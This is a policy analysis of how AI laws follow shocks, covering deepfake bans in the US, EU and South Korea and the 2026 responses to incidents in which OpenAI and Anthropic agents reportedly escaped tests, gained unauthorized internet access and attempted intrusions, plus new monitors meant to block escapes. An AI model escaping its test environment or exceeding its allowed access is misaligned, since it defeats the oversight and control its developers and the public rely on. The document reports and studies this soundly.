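New York also saved time by copying. Its governor could borrow from a statute the industry was already preparing to obey, much as the Cambridge council had borrowed the NIH guidelines in 1977.

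### Laws against intimate deepfakes

In October 2023, girls at high schools in Texas and New Jersey learned that classmates had used AI to make nude images of them. Some of the victims and their families campaigned for a federal law. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it unanimously that December, but the Congress ended before the House voted, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The House approved the bill by 409 votes to 2, and Trump, whose wife had campaigned for it, signed it on May 19, 2025.

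The act's criminal ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect immediately. Since May 19, 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but neither rule restricts what an AI company may build.

Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, triggered the EU's ban. Users of the social network X could ask it to undress people in photographs. By early January 2026 it was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission opened an investigation under existing rules for online platforms.

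Seven weeks earlier, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone its duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that the November 2025 proposal did not mention sexual deepfakes. In La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), Spain claims to have suggested a ban in January, though a government has an interest in taking the credit. Support extended beyond Spain's government. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) mentions a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament and calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal."

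The ministers added the ban to their version on March 13, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and the Parliament adopted its version on March 26. The institutions agreed on a common text on May 7. The Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The EU signed the regulation on July 8 and published it on July 24, and it entered into force on July 27 (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026). The ban has applied since December 2, 2026.

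The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider is liable, even if it says it intended a different use, when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and it has not added adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), more than twice the maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones.

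### South Korea, with and without a scandal

South Korea passed a broad AI law without any AI disaster. Legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, and the earlier ones lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on December 26, 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present in favor. The president had declared martial law three weeks before the vote, and the Assembly had since impeached him. The act became law on January 21, 2025, and took effect a year later.

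The act promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it, which helps explain the near-unanimous vote. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of the largest models. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. An AI law can evidently pass without a disaster to prompt it if it has broad support, at least when it requires little of companies.

The same Assembly moved much faster on deepfakes. In late August 2024, reports revealed networks of Telegram chat groups in which users shared fake sexual images of students, teachers and soldiers. About a month later, the Assembly voted to make it a crime even to possess or view such images. The amendment took effect in mid-October.

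### Do laws with identifiable victims pass faster?

The table counts days from the event or, where there was none, from the first bill.

| Rule | Starting point | What existed then | Days to enactment | Days until its main duties applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order against ChatGPT | ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Data-protection law | 120 (order) | 120 |
| China's Interim Measures | ChatGPT | Similar rules, five days old | 222 | 258 |
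| EU duties on general-purpose models | ChatGPT | Proposal of April 2021 | 561 | 976 |
| Six-month training pause | Open letter, March 22, 2023 | No draft | No law | None |
| California's SB 53 | Veto of SB 1047, September 29, 2024 | Vetoed bill | 365 | 459 |
| New York's RAISE Act | First bill, March 2025 | SB 1047 as a model | About 290 | About 670 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | First bill, 2020 | No AI statute | More than 4 years | More than 5 years |
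| South Korea's deepfake amendment | Telegram scandal, late August 2024 | Existing offense | About 50 | About 50 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | School cases, October 2023 | No bill | About 590 | About 590 (crime); 960 (platforms) |
| EU ban on nudification | Grok images, early January 2026 | Omnibus proposal without a ban | About 185 | About 330 |

The narrow laws were clearly faster in Europe and South Korea. The EU took about six months after the Grok images and more than 18 after ChatGPT, while South Korea took weeks instead of years.

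The American evidence that narrow AI laws pass faster is weaker. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on deepfakes, took 335 days from first introduction to signature. New York's RAISE Act, on frontier safety, took about 290, and California took 600 days from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. These figures are hard to compare because state legislatures have fewer veto points than Congress. Still, Congress passed the deepfake bill and had passed no bill on frontier safety. China's deep-synthesis rules are another exception, since they addressed a narrow problem and still took several years.

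Even the European gap was partly the result of a deadline. The AI Act's high-risk duties would have started on August 2, 2026, so governments that wanted to postpone them had to finish the Omnibus before then. The deepfake ban was part of that bill. It would probably have taken longer if the Commission had proposed it separately, although hardly anyone opposed it in principle.

A clearer difference is that all three laws against intimate deepfakes prohibit something outright, while the American frontier laws lost their prohibitions in the legislative process and kept duties to disclose and report. Few companies will defend software that makes fake nude images of schoolgirls, and everyone can recognize the harm. The worst harms from frontier models are still predictions, experts disagree about how likely they are, and a ban on releasing the models would affect some of the country's most valuable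 companies. An AI incident with named victims is therefore likely to lead to a ban on the particular misuse well before it leads to general rules on training powerful models.

### Whether shocks start laws or change them

ChatGPT led China to write a new instrument, though it largely rewrote rules China had just finished. In the EU, ChatGPT led to changes in a proposal that was already more than a year and a half old. The Grok scandal led EU lawmakers to add a ban to a bill meant to lighten the AI Act, and the outcry over couriers led to an added provision in rules about news feeds. The deepfake scandal in South Korea led lawmakers there to extend an existing criminal offence.

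The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the best example of a shock that started a law, since its sponsors wrote the bill after the school cases, although members of Congress had for years proposed bills against sharing real intimate images. No single shock led to the frontier laws in California and New York or to South Korea's basic act. They came from a few persistent legislators, and the main events in their history were a veto, an expert report and the end of a parliamentary term.

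Other bills failed, and no shock revived them. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and it died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended at the prime minister's request. ChatGPT's launch brought the bill more attention and led the government to propose amendments on general-purpose systems, much as EU lawmakers did, but the bill never left committee.

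A shock's effect on the law therefore depends partly on luck. The Grok images spread seven weeks after the Commission proposed a bill to amend the AI Act. A year earlier, there would have been no bill to change, and the Commission would first have had to decide whether to propose one.

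## The 2026 training pauses and the laws that followed

When AI agents entered outside systems during tests in July 2026, members of Congress already had a draft bill they could have adapted in response. By early December, Congress had not passed that bill or any other that puts safety duties on frontier developers. California had enacted two laws on AI auditing, but both had been before its legislature since February 2025. Leading AI companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House.

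It is too early to call this a failure to legislate. December 5 was 137 days after OpenAI disclosed the first incidents on July 21. Germany's reactor law came 138 days after its moratorium began, and the Radio Act came 120 days after the *Titanic* sank. But after the later American disasters, from Elixir Sulfanilamide to the 737 MAX, the fastest federal law took 257 days. Congress will not be slower than that until April 2027.

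### What stopped and for how long

The exact start date of OpenAI's first pause is not publicly known. The company announced on August 18 that it had paused some training for two weeks, but it did not answer questions about when the pause began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) puts the start in late July. Besides the incidents, OpenAI was responding to tests suggesting that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI released Astra in early September, so the pause did not delay its release for long.

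Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and revealed its pause on September 1. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also suspended, for several weeks, the riskier practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that most of this training had resumed with new automatic monitoring. Some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review or a better version of the monitor.

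Between the two disclosures, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, including technical tools and rules. They did not yet ask anyone to pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the first signatories. A day later, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. The heads of the main laboratories had not signed the 2023 call for a six-month halt.

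Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. The letter may have made them easier to announce, but both companies attributed their pauses to the incidents, and OpenAI's may have started before the letter appeared.

The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Tan's race model leads to the same conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at the Capitol on July 29 that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development, and that his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

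On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws joined in with a letter that called the models' behavior "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, 2026). They demanded that the companies coordinate on a slower pace, and did not expect a statute to arrive in time.

### Four rivals in nine hours

On Saturday, September 12, the leaders of four competing AI companies endorsed slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed at 7 p.m. but added that the details needed work.

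Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," with offices and company laptops, and Altman promised to do the same. Amodei also wanted the companies to agree, with help from the US and other democratic governments, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors to coordinate. None of the four committed to a particular speed.

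Critics doubted that the companies meant it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to shape the rules for their own benefit. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, criticized OpenAI from the opposite side. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he points to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. This is the pattern Chesterman described, in which companies accept regulation in theory but fight specific proposals.

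Eight days after the endorsements, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to the internet during a test. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for a second time and said the halt would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. According to Kahn, the safeguards OpenAI had announced in August were insufficient.

### Six bills and no majority

The most complete federal bill predated all of this. On June 4, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a framework explaining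 how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover models used only internally, including the danger that a model evades oversight. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

In exchange, the bill would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (see also Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A sunset clause would end the preemption on a set date unless Congress renewed it, and state laws on how people use AI would not be affected. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, a former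 Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a floor for state law into a ceiling.

The draft already covered models that escape their developers' control, so the July incidents should have helped it. By mid-September its sponsors had a bill but still lacked the votes to advance it. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was by then citing Trahan's work as evidence of what his party was doing on AI.

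Senators were further behind. The majority leader, John Thune, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, on a bill that built on one Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. They had not released the text by September 15. Asked about the bill's chances, Thune said "we'll see," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, first introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control.

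Two other proposals dealt with shutting models down. House members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a milder version, the AI Emergency Button Act, in which the company would control the switch. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast route that any one senator can block. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reports that Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it. Senators never voted on the bill, though Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes Paul's objection as the Senate blocking it. Kennedy could still have tried the ordinary route through committee, but there was little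 time left.

Only one bill, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on September 23, would have turned the companies' pauses into law. It would ban "superintelligence," which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also halt advanced AI development until the government had created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had written safety rules, which could take years. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants stricter rules, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach."

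Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 14. Luca and colleagues found that bills also multiplied after mass shootings, whether or not laws followed.

| Measure | First public | Latest known step by early December 2026 | New legal duty for developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | June 4, 2026 (draft) | Introduced; short of support in mid-September | No |
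| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill | Earlier version in the previous Congress | In negotiation, with no text released by September 15 | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Short of support in mid-September | No |
| Lieu–Moran bill | By mid-September 2026 | Short of support in mid-September | No |
| Kennedy bill | September 2026 | Blocked by one objection, September 16 | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | September 2026 | Unveiled September 23 | No |
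| White House Accord | September 29, 2026 | Signed; first deadline December 31 | No, voluntary |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | February 2025 | Signed by the end of September | Rules mainly for auditors and verifiers |
| California's expert recommendations | November 18, 2026 | Proposal | No |

Any of the six federal bills that has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse with this Congress.

### An accord without penalties

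The administration could already restrict frontier models, and it had restricted several in the two months before the employees' letter, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In June, President Donald Trump had also signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models.

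Trump used this in September to argue that Congress had nothing to add. He called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." He had a point about releases, but it is much less clear that export controls cover what a company does with an unreleased model on its own computers, where the July incidents began.

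On September 29, after a meeting at the White House, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". It sets no penalty for companies that break it.

The accord later gained deadlines. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have accepted outside auditors about five months after the first disclosure, sooner than most legislatures could have required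 them. But the standards are due a month later, so the auditors may at first have little to check the companies against.

The accord is also more likely than the pauses to weaken demand for a law, because in the United States it comes much closer to the near-complete participation that mattered in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments.

### California's two laws and its proposals

Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September with an executive order convening experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and explore ways to ensure that dangerous models could be shut down. The order also directed agencies to speed up work on two new statutes. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI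 safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Legislators had introduced the two bills in February 2025, 17 months before the incidents, and Newsom had signed both by the end of September 2026. The incidents therefore did not produce the bills, though they may have helped them become law and certainly gave the governor a reason to hurry their implementation. The laws' duties also fall mainly on those who check AI developers. Newsom's experts later listed mandatory outside oversight of developers as something the state still needed.

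Newsom signed more AI laws on September 30, 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Most of them, as listed in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), deal with matters such as firing workers by algorithm, medical decisions and watermarks, so it would be a mistake to count them as a response to the incidents. The one closest to catastrophic risk requires companies that sell synthetic genes to verify their customers.

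The experts' report of November 18 is where the incidents had a visible effect on content. It contains proposals, none of which is law:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each write its own.
- Developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more incidents and have verified ways to shut a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
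- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included both shutdown capability and outside audits. The shock therefore seems to have changed the veto player's position, which is necessary for stricter law to pass under Tsebelis's theory. But the change came after California's legislature had finished passing bills for the year on August 31, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. A new legislature and a new governor will decide what becomes of the proposals.

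### New York, Europe, Britain and China

None of these governments is known to have adopted a new binding act because of the summer's incidents, though some rules took effect at a time that makes them look like a response.

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but EU lawmakers had set that date two years earlier. They had also agreed before the disclosure to ban sexual deepfakes from December. The AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce the risk of losing control of them, so the Commission can investigate an incident of this kind without a new law. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, also predates the disclosure, as it dates from December 2025. Illinois's frontier law was not a reaction either, since Trahan's office had listed it in June among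 the laws her bill would affect.

Britain had more direct experience of the problem than most countries, since one of Anthropic's incidents occurred during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The incident did not lead to the frontier AI statute the government had promised in 2024. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign of comparable alarm in China, which still had no general AI law in October.

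### Why Congress had not acted

The simplest explanation is that Congress had little time. The four executives spoke out 52 days before the midterm elections, and members of Congress were about to leave to campaign. Some pleaded with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged on September 16 that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, also mentioned the tight schedule and other priorities.

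But leaders choose how to use the time they have. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, at the height of the alarm. Australia's parliament passed its law on violent videos in two days with an election approaching, because both main parties wanted it. Kennedy expected a wider AI bill to remain impossible even in the weeks after the election, when lack of time would be less of an excuse. Lack of time better explains why no law passed in September than why none had passed by December.

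Trump's opposition matters more. With a veto likely, Republican leaders had little reason to use scarce floor time on a strict bill, and Johnson openly sided with the president, saying that companies could "self-police." Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax," though he too wanted rules to start with the industry. But Trump's opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress also passed no frontier law in 2023 or 2024, when Joe Biden was using executive powers to oversee developers and would probably have signed one.

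Fear of China explains the rejection of a pause. Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei conceded part of the argument, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed. Competition with China is a poor argument against the Obernolte–Trahan bill, though, because publishing a safety framework and reporting on risks would take a developer very little time.

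Preemption divides people over the disclosure bills but is largely irrelevant to a ban. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, and safety groups that liked much of the Obernolte–Trahan draft opposed it for the same reason. Similar disputes helped stop the recombinant DNA bills in 1978 and the self-driving car bill in 2018, so preemption deserves more weight than it got in September. It still doesn't explain what happened to Kennedy's bill, which Paul stopped because he thought senators did not understand the technology well enough.

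Members of Congress disagreed about what an AI law should do. They were "all over the map" even within their own parties, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026), and their proposals ranged from a kill switch controlled by companies to a national halt. Senators did not expect any of the three proposals then most prominent in the Senate to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) saw more willingness to regulate than before, but no quick path to a law.

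The lack of an agreed plan and the president's opposition look like the strongest of the five explanations, and each problem makes the other worse. A party with no agreed plan can't put much pressure on a president, and members have little reason to settle on a plan that he will veto. In Kingdon's theory, a law needs a ready proposal, and in 2026 there were too many. Drafts and public support from the industry both existed, so neither is enough to produce a law within a few months.

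Most Americans supported AI regulation, so public opinion was not the obstacle to legislation. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 58% worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far. Both surveys predate the incidents, and neither asked people to choose between actual bills, so they don't measure support for preemption or kill switches. They also don't measure how much people cared about having rules. AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 campaign, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), so members of Congress risked few votes by waiting.

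### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. This moves Congress towards stricter rules, but the president can still veto them. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, concludes that only light rules can survive, and welcomes that.

Trump's position softened a little in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A law that requires disclosure and incident reports may be compatible with both statements. The president would probably want it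 to preempt state law, and Democrats will now be able to refuse. Smith thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

### The case for waiting

Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, argues that Paul was right to object because lawmakers should understand AI before they regulate it.

The facts were still coming in. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, and METR, an independent evaluator, was reviewing what had happened at both companies. Anyone drafting a law in August would have assumed that OpenAI's new safeguards worked. Congress took almost 22 months to legislate after the second 737 MAX crash, much of it spent on investigation. Chinese regulators had to add new rules on generative AI less than eight months after finishing a set on deepfakes.

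Companies can also act much faster than a legislature. Within weeks, OpenAI had built monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if nobody resolves the alert in time. Anthropic's monitor blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. A statute that specified such tools might have required companies to keep using an early version.

This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules in September, and a fair one against Kennedy's bill, which would have passed without a hearing. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report incidents. Lawmakers don't need to understand a technology fully before they require companies to tell them what went wrong with it, and they would learn about it from the reports. In September the public depended on what the companies chose to reveal. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said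 the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and should have one. That same month, the research firm Transluce reported evidence of another attempted intrusion by an OpenAI agent, and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions about it.

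## The search for a binding international agreement on AI

National law applies only within a country's borders, but the companies that train frontier models compete worldwide. Only an agreement between governments could put the same duties on American and Chinese developers. In early December 2026, no treaty written for AI was known to be in force. Older treaties on human rights and the laws of war bind governments that use AI, but none of them limits how a company trains a model.

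### One treaty with one ratification

The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council adopted the convention on May 17, 2024, and opened it for signature that September. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it enters into force a little over three months after five signatories, including three Council members, ratify it.

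The convention had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. In late October the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed one ratification, by the EU on May 15, 2026. The convention still needed at least four more, including three from Council members such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine, because the EU is not a member. If those four had arrived on December 5, the convention would enter into force on April 1, 2027, almost three years after its adoption, which is an ordinary delay for a treaty.

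The convention would change little for frontier developers if it entered into force. Its text (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent escaped and read private data might fall under that exception, but training a dangerous model inside a secure laboratory would not.

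Each government also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures." Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures. The EU declared that it would rely on the AI Act, so its ratification adds almost no new obligations for developers there. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treatment of public and private users to the setting where governments negotiated the treaty. A human rights body was always much more likely to write rules about how governments treat people than about loss of control.

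### What the United Nations can order

The UN's AI bodies have no power to make binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views. The UN's earlier Global Digital Compact was also non-binding. Chesterman, the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious at the UN's 2024 summit. That year the UN found that only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other countries belonged to none.

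The UN Security Council can impose duties on all UN members without their ratification. It did so for weapons technology in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all countries to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A resolution on AI could therefore be the fastest way to create a binding global rule. But the United States and China can each veto one, so this would work only if both already agree. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council on AI's risks on September 23, 2026, though a briefing imposes no duties on members.

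The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published on September 22, 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross, with robust enforcement. Three research groups organized it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates. The call's examples of possible red lines included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without human approval.

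With less than four weeks left, governments had not reached such an agreement. The nuclear accident conventions took five months after Chernobyl, so fifteen months was not an absurd timetable, but in 1986 the governments concerned wanted to negotiate. Two days after the red-lines call, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China had proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation that July, but this was far less than accepting enforceable limits on its own companies.

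Writing the red lines would also have been harder than calling for them. In a book Chesterman reviews, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that governments can ban AI techniques, because the same technique serves harmless and harmful purposes. Bans on particular outcomes have worked better in the past, but they require negotiators to specify the harm. A ban on AI in nuclear command is easy to state, and Maas finds it gaining support. The ban Chesterman most wants, on "uncontrollable AI," is much harder to turn into a rule that an inspector could apply before the system exists.

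### An alert channel between Washington and Beijing

Talks between the two leading AI powers, which had begun before the summer's incidents, went further than anything at the UN. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an official dialogue when Trump visited China in May. Delegations discussed AI again just before Xi's return visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

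After Xi's visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists them seventh of eight outcomes. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls the technology "Super Intelligence." According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on that name, but the Chinese text uses "AI."

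The announcement came 66 days after OpenAI disclosed the first incidents, less than half the time it took to adopt the Chernobyl notification convention. But the convention is a treaty with a defined, though weak, duty to report. The channel rests on parallel press statements, so neither government breaks a legal obligation if it stays silent.

Most of the details that would make the channel useful were still undecided in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on what would count as serious, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union attached an annex specifying the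 cable route and equipment when they agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

The threshold for what counts as an incident matters most. If only fatal incidents count, the intrusions of July 2026 would not qualify. Developers learn of incidents first, but no federal statute requires frontier developers to report them to the federal government, and California's law sends reports to the state. The US government could therefore promise China a prompt warning and still not learn of an incident until it became public.

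Xi said that China and the United States should each use their strengths rather than guard against each other, and should keep AI under human control, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump said that AI concerned humanity's future, and he favored more cooperation. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Each position suits the speaker's country, since China is behind and the United States is ahead, so neither is good evidence of what the speaker would sign.

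Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit. Analysts still thought the smaller steps were worthwhile, including a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders personally.

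Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also lists this exchange among the dialogue's aims. At the meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum guardrails, but this account deserves little weight because it is hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks that day.

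A day later, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This broadens the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement comes closest to one of the red lines the 2025 campaign wanted, but without the enforcement.

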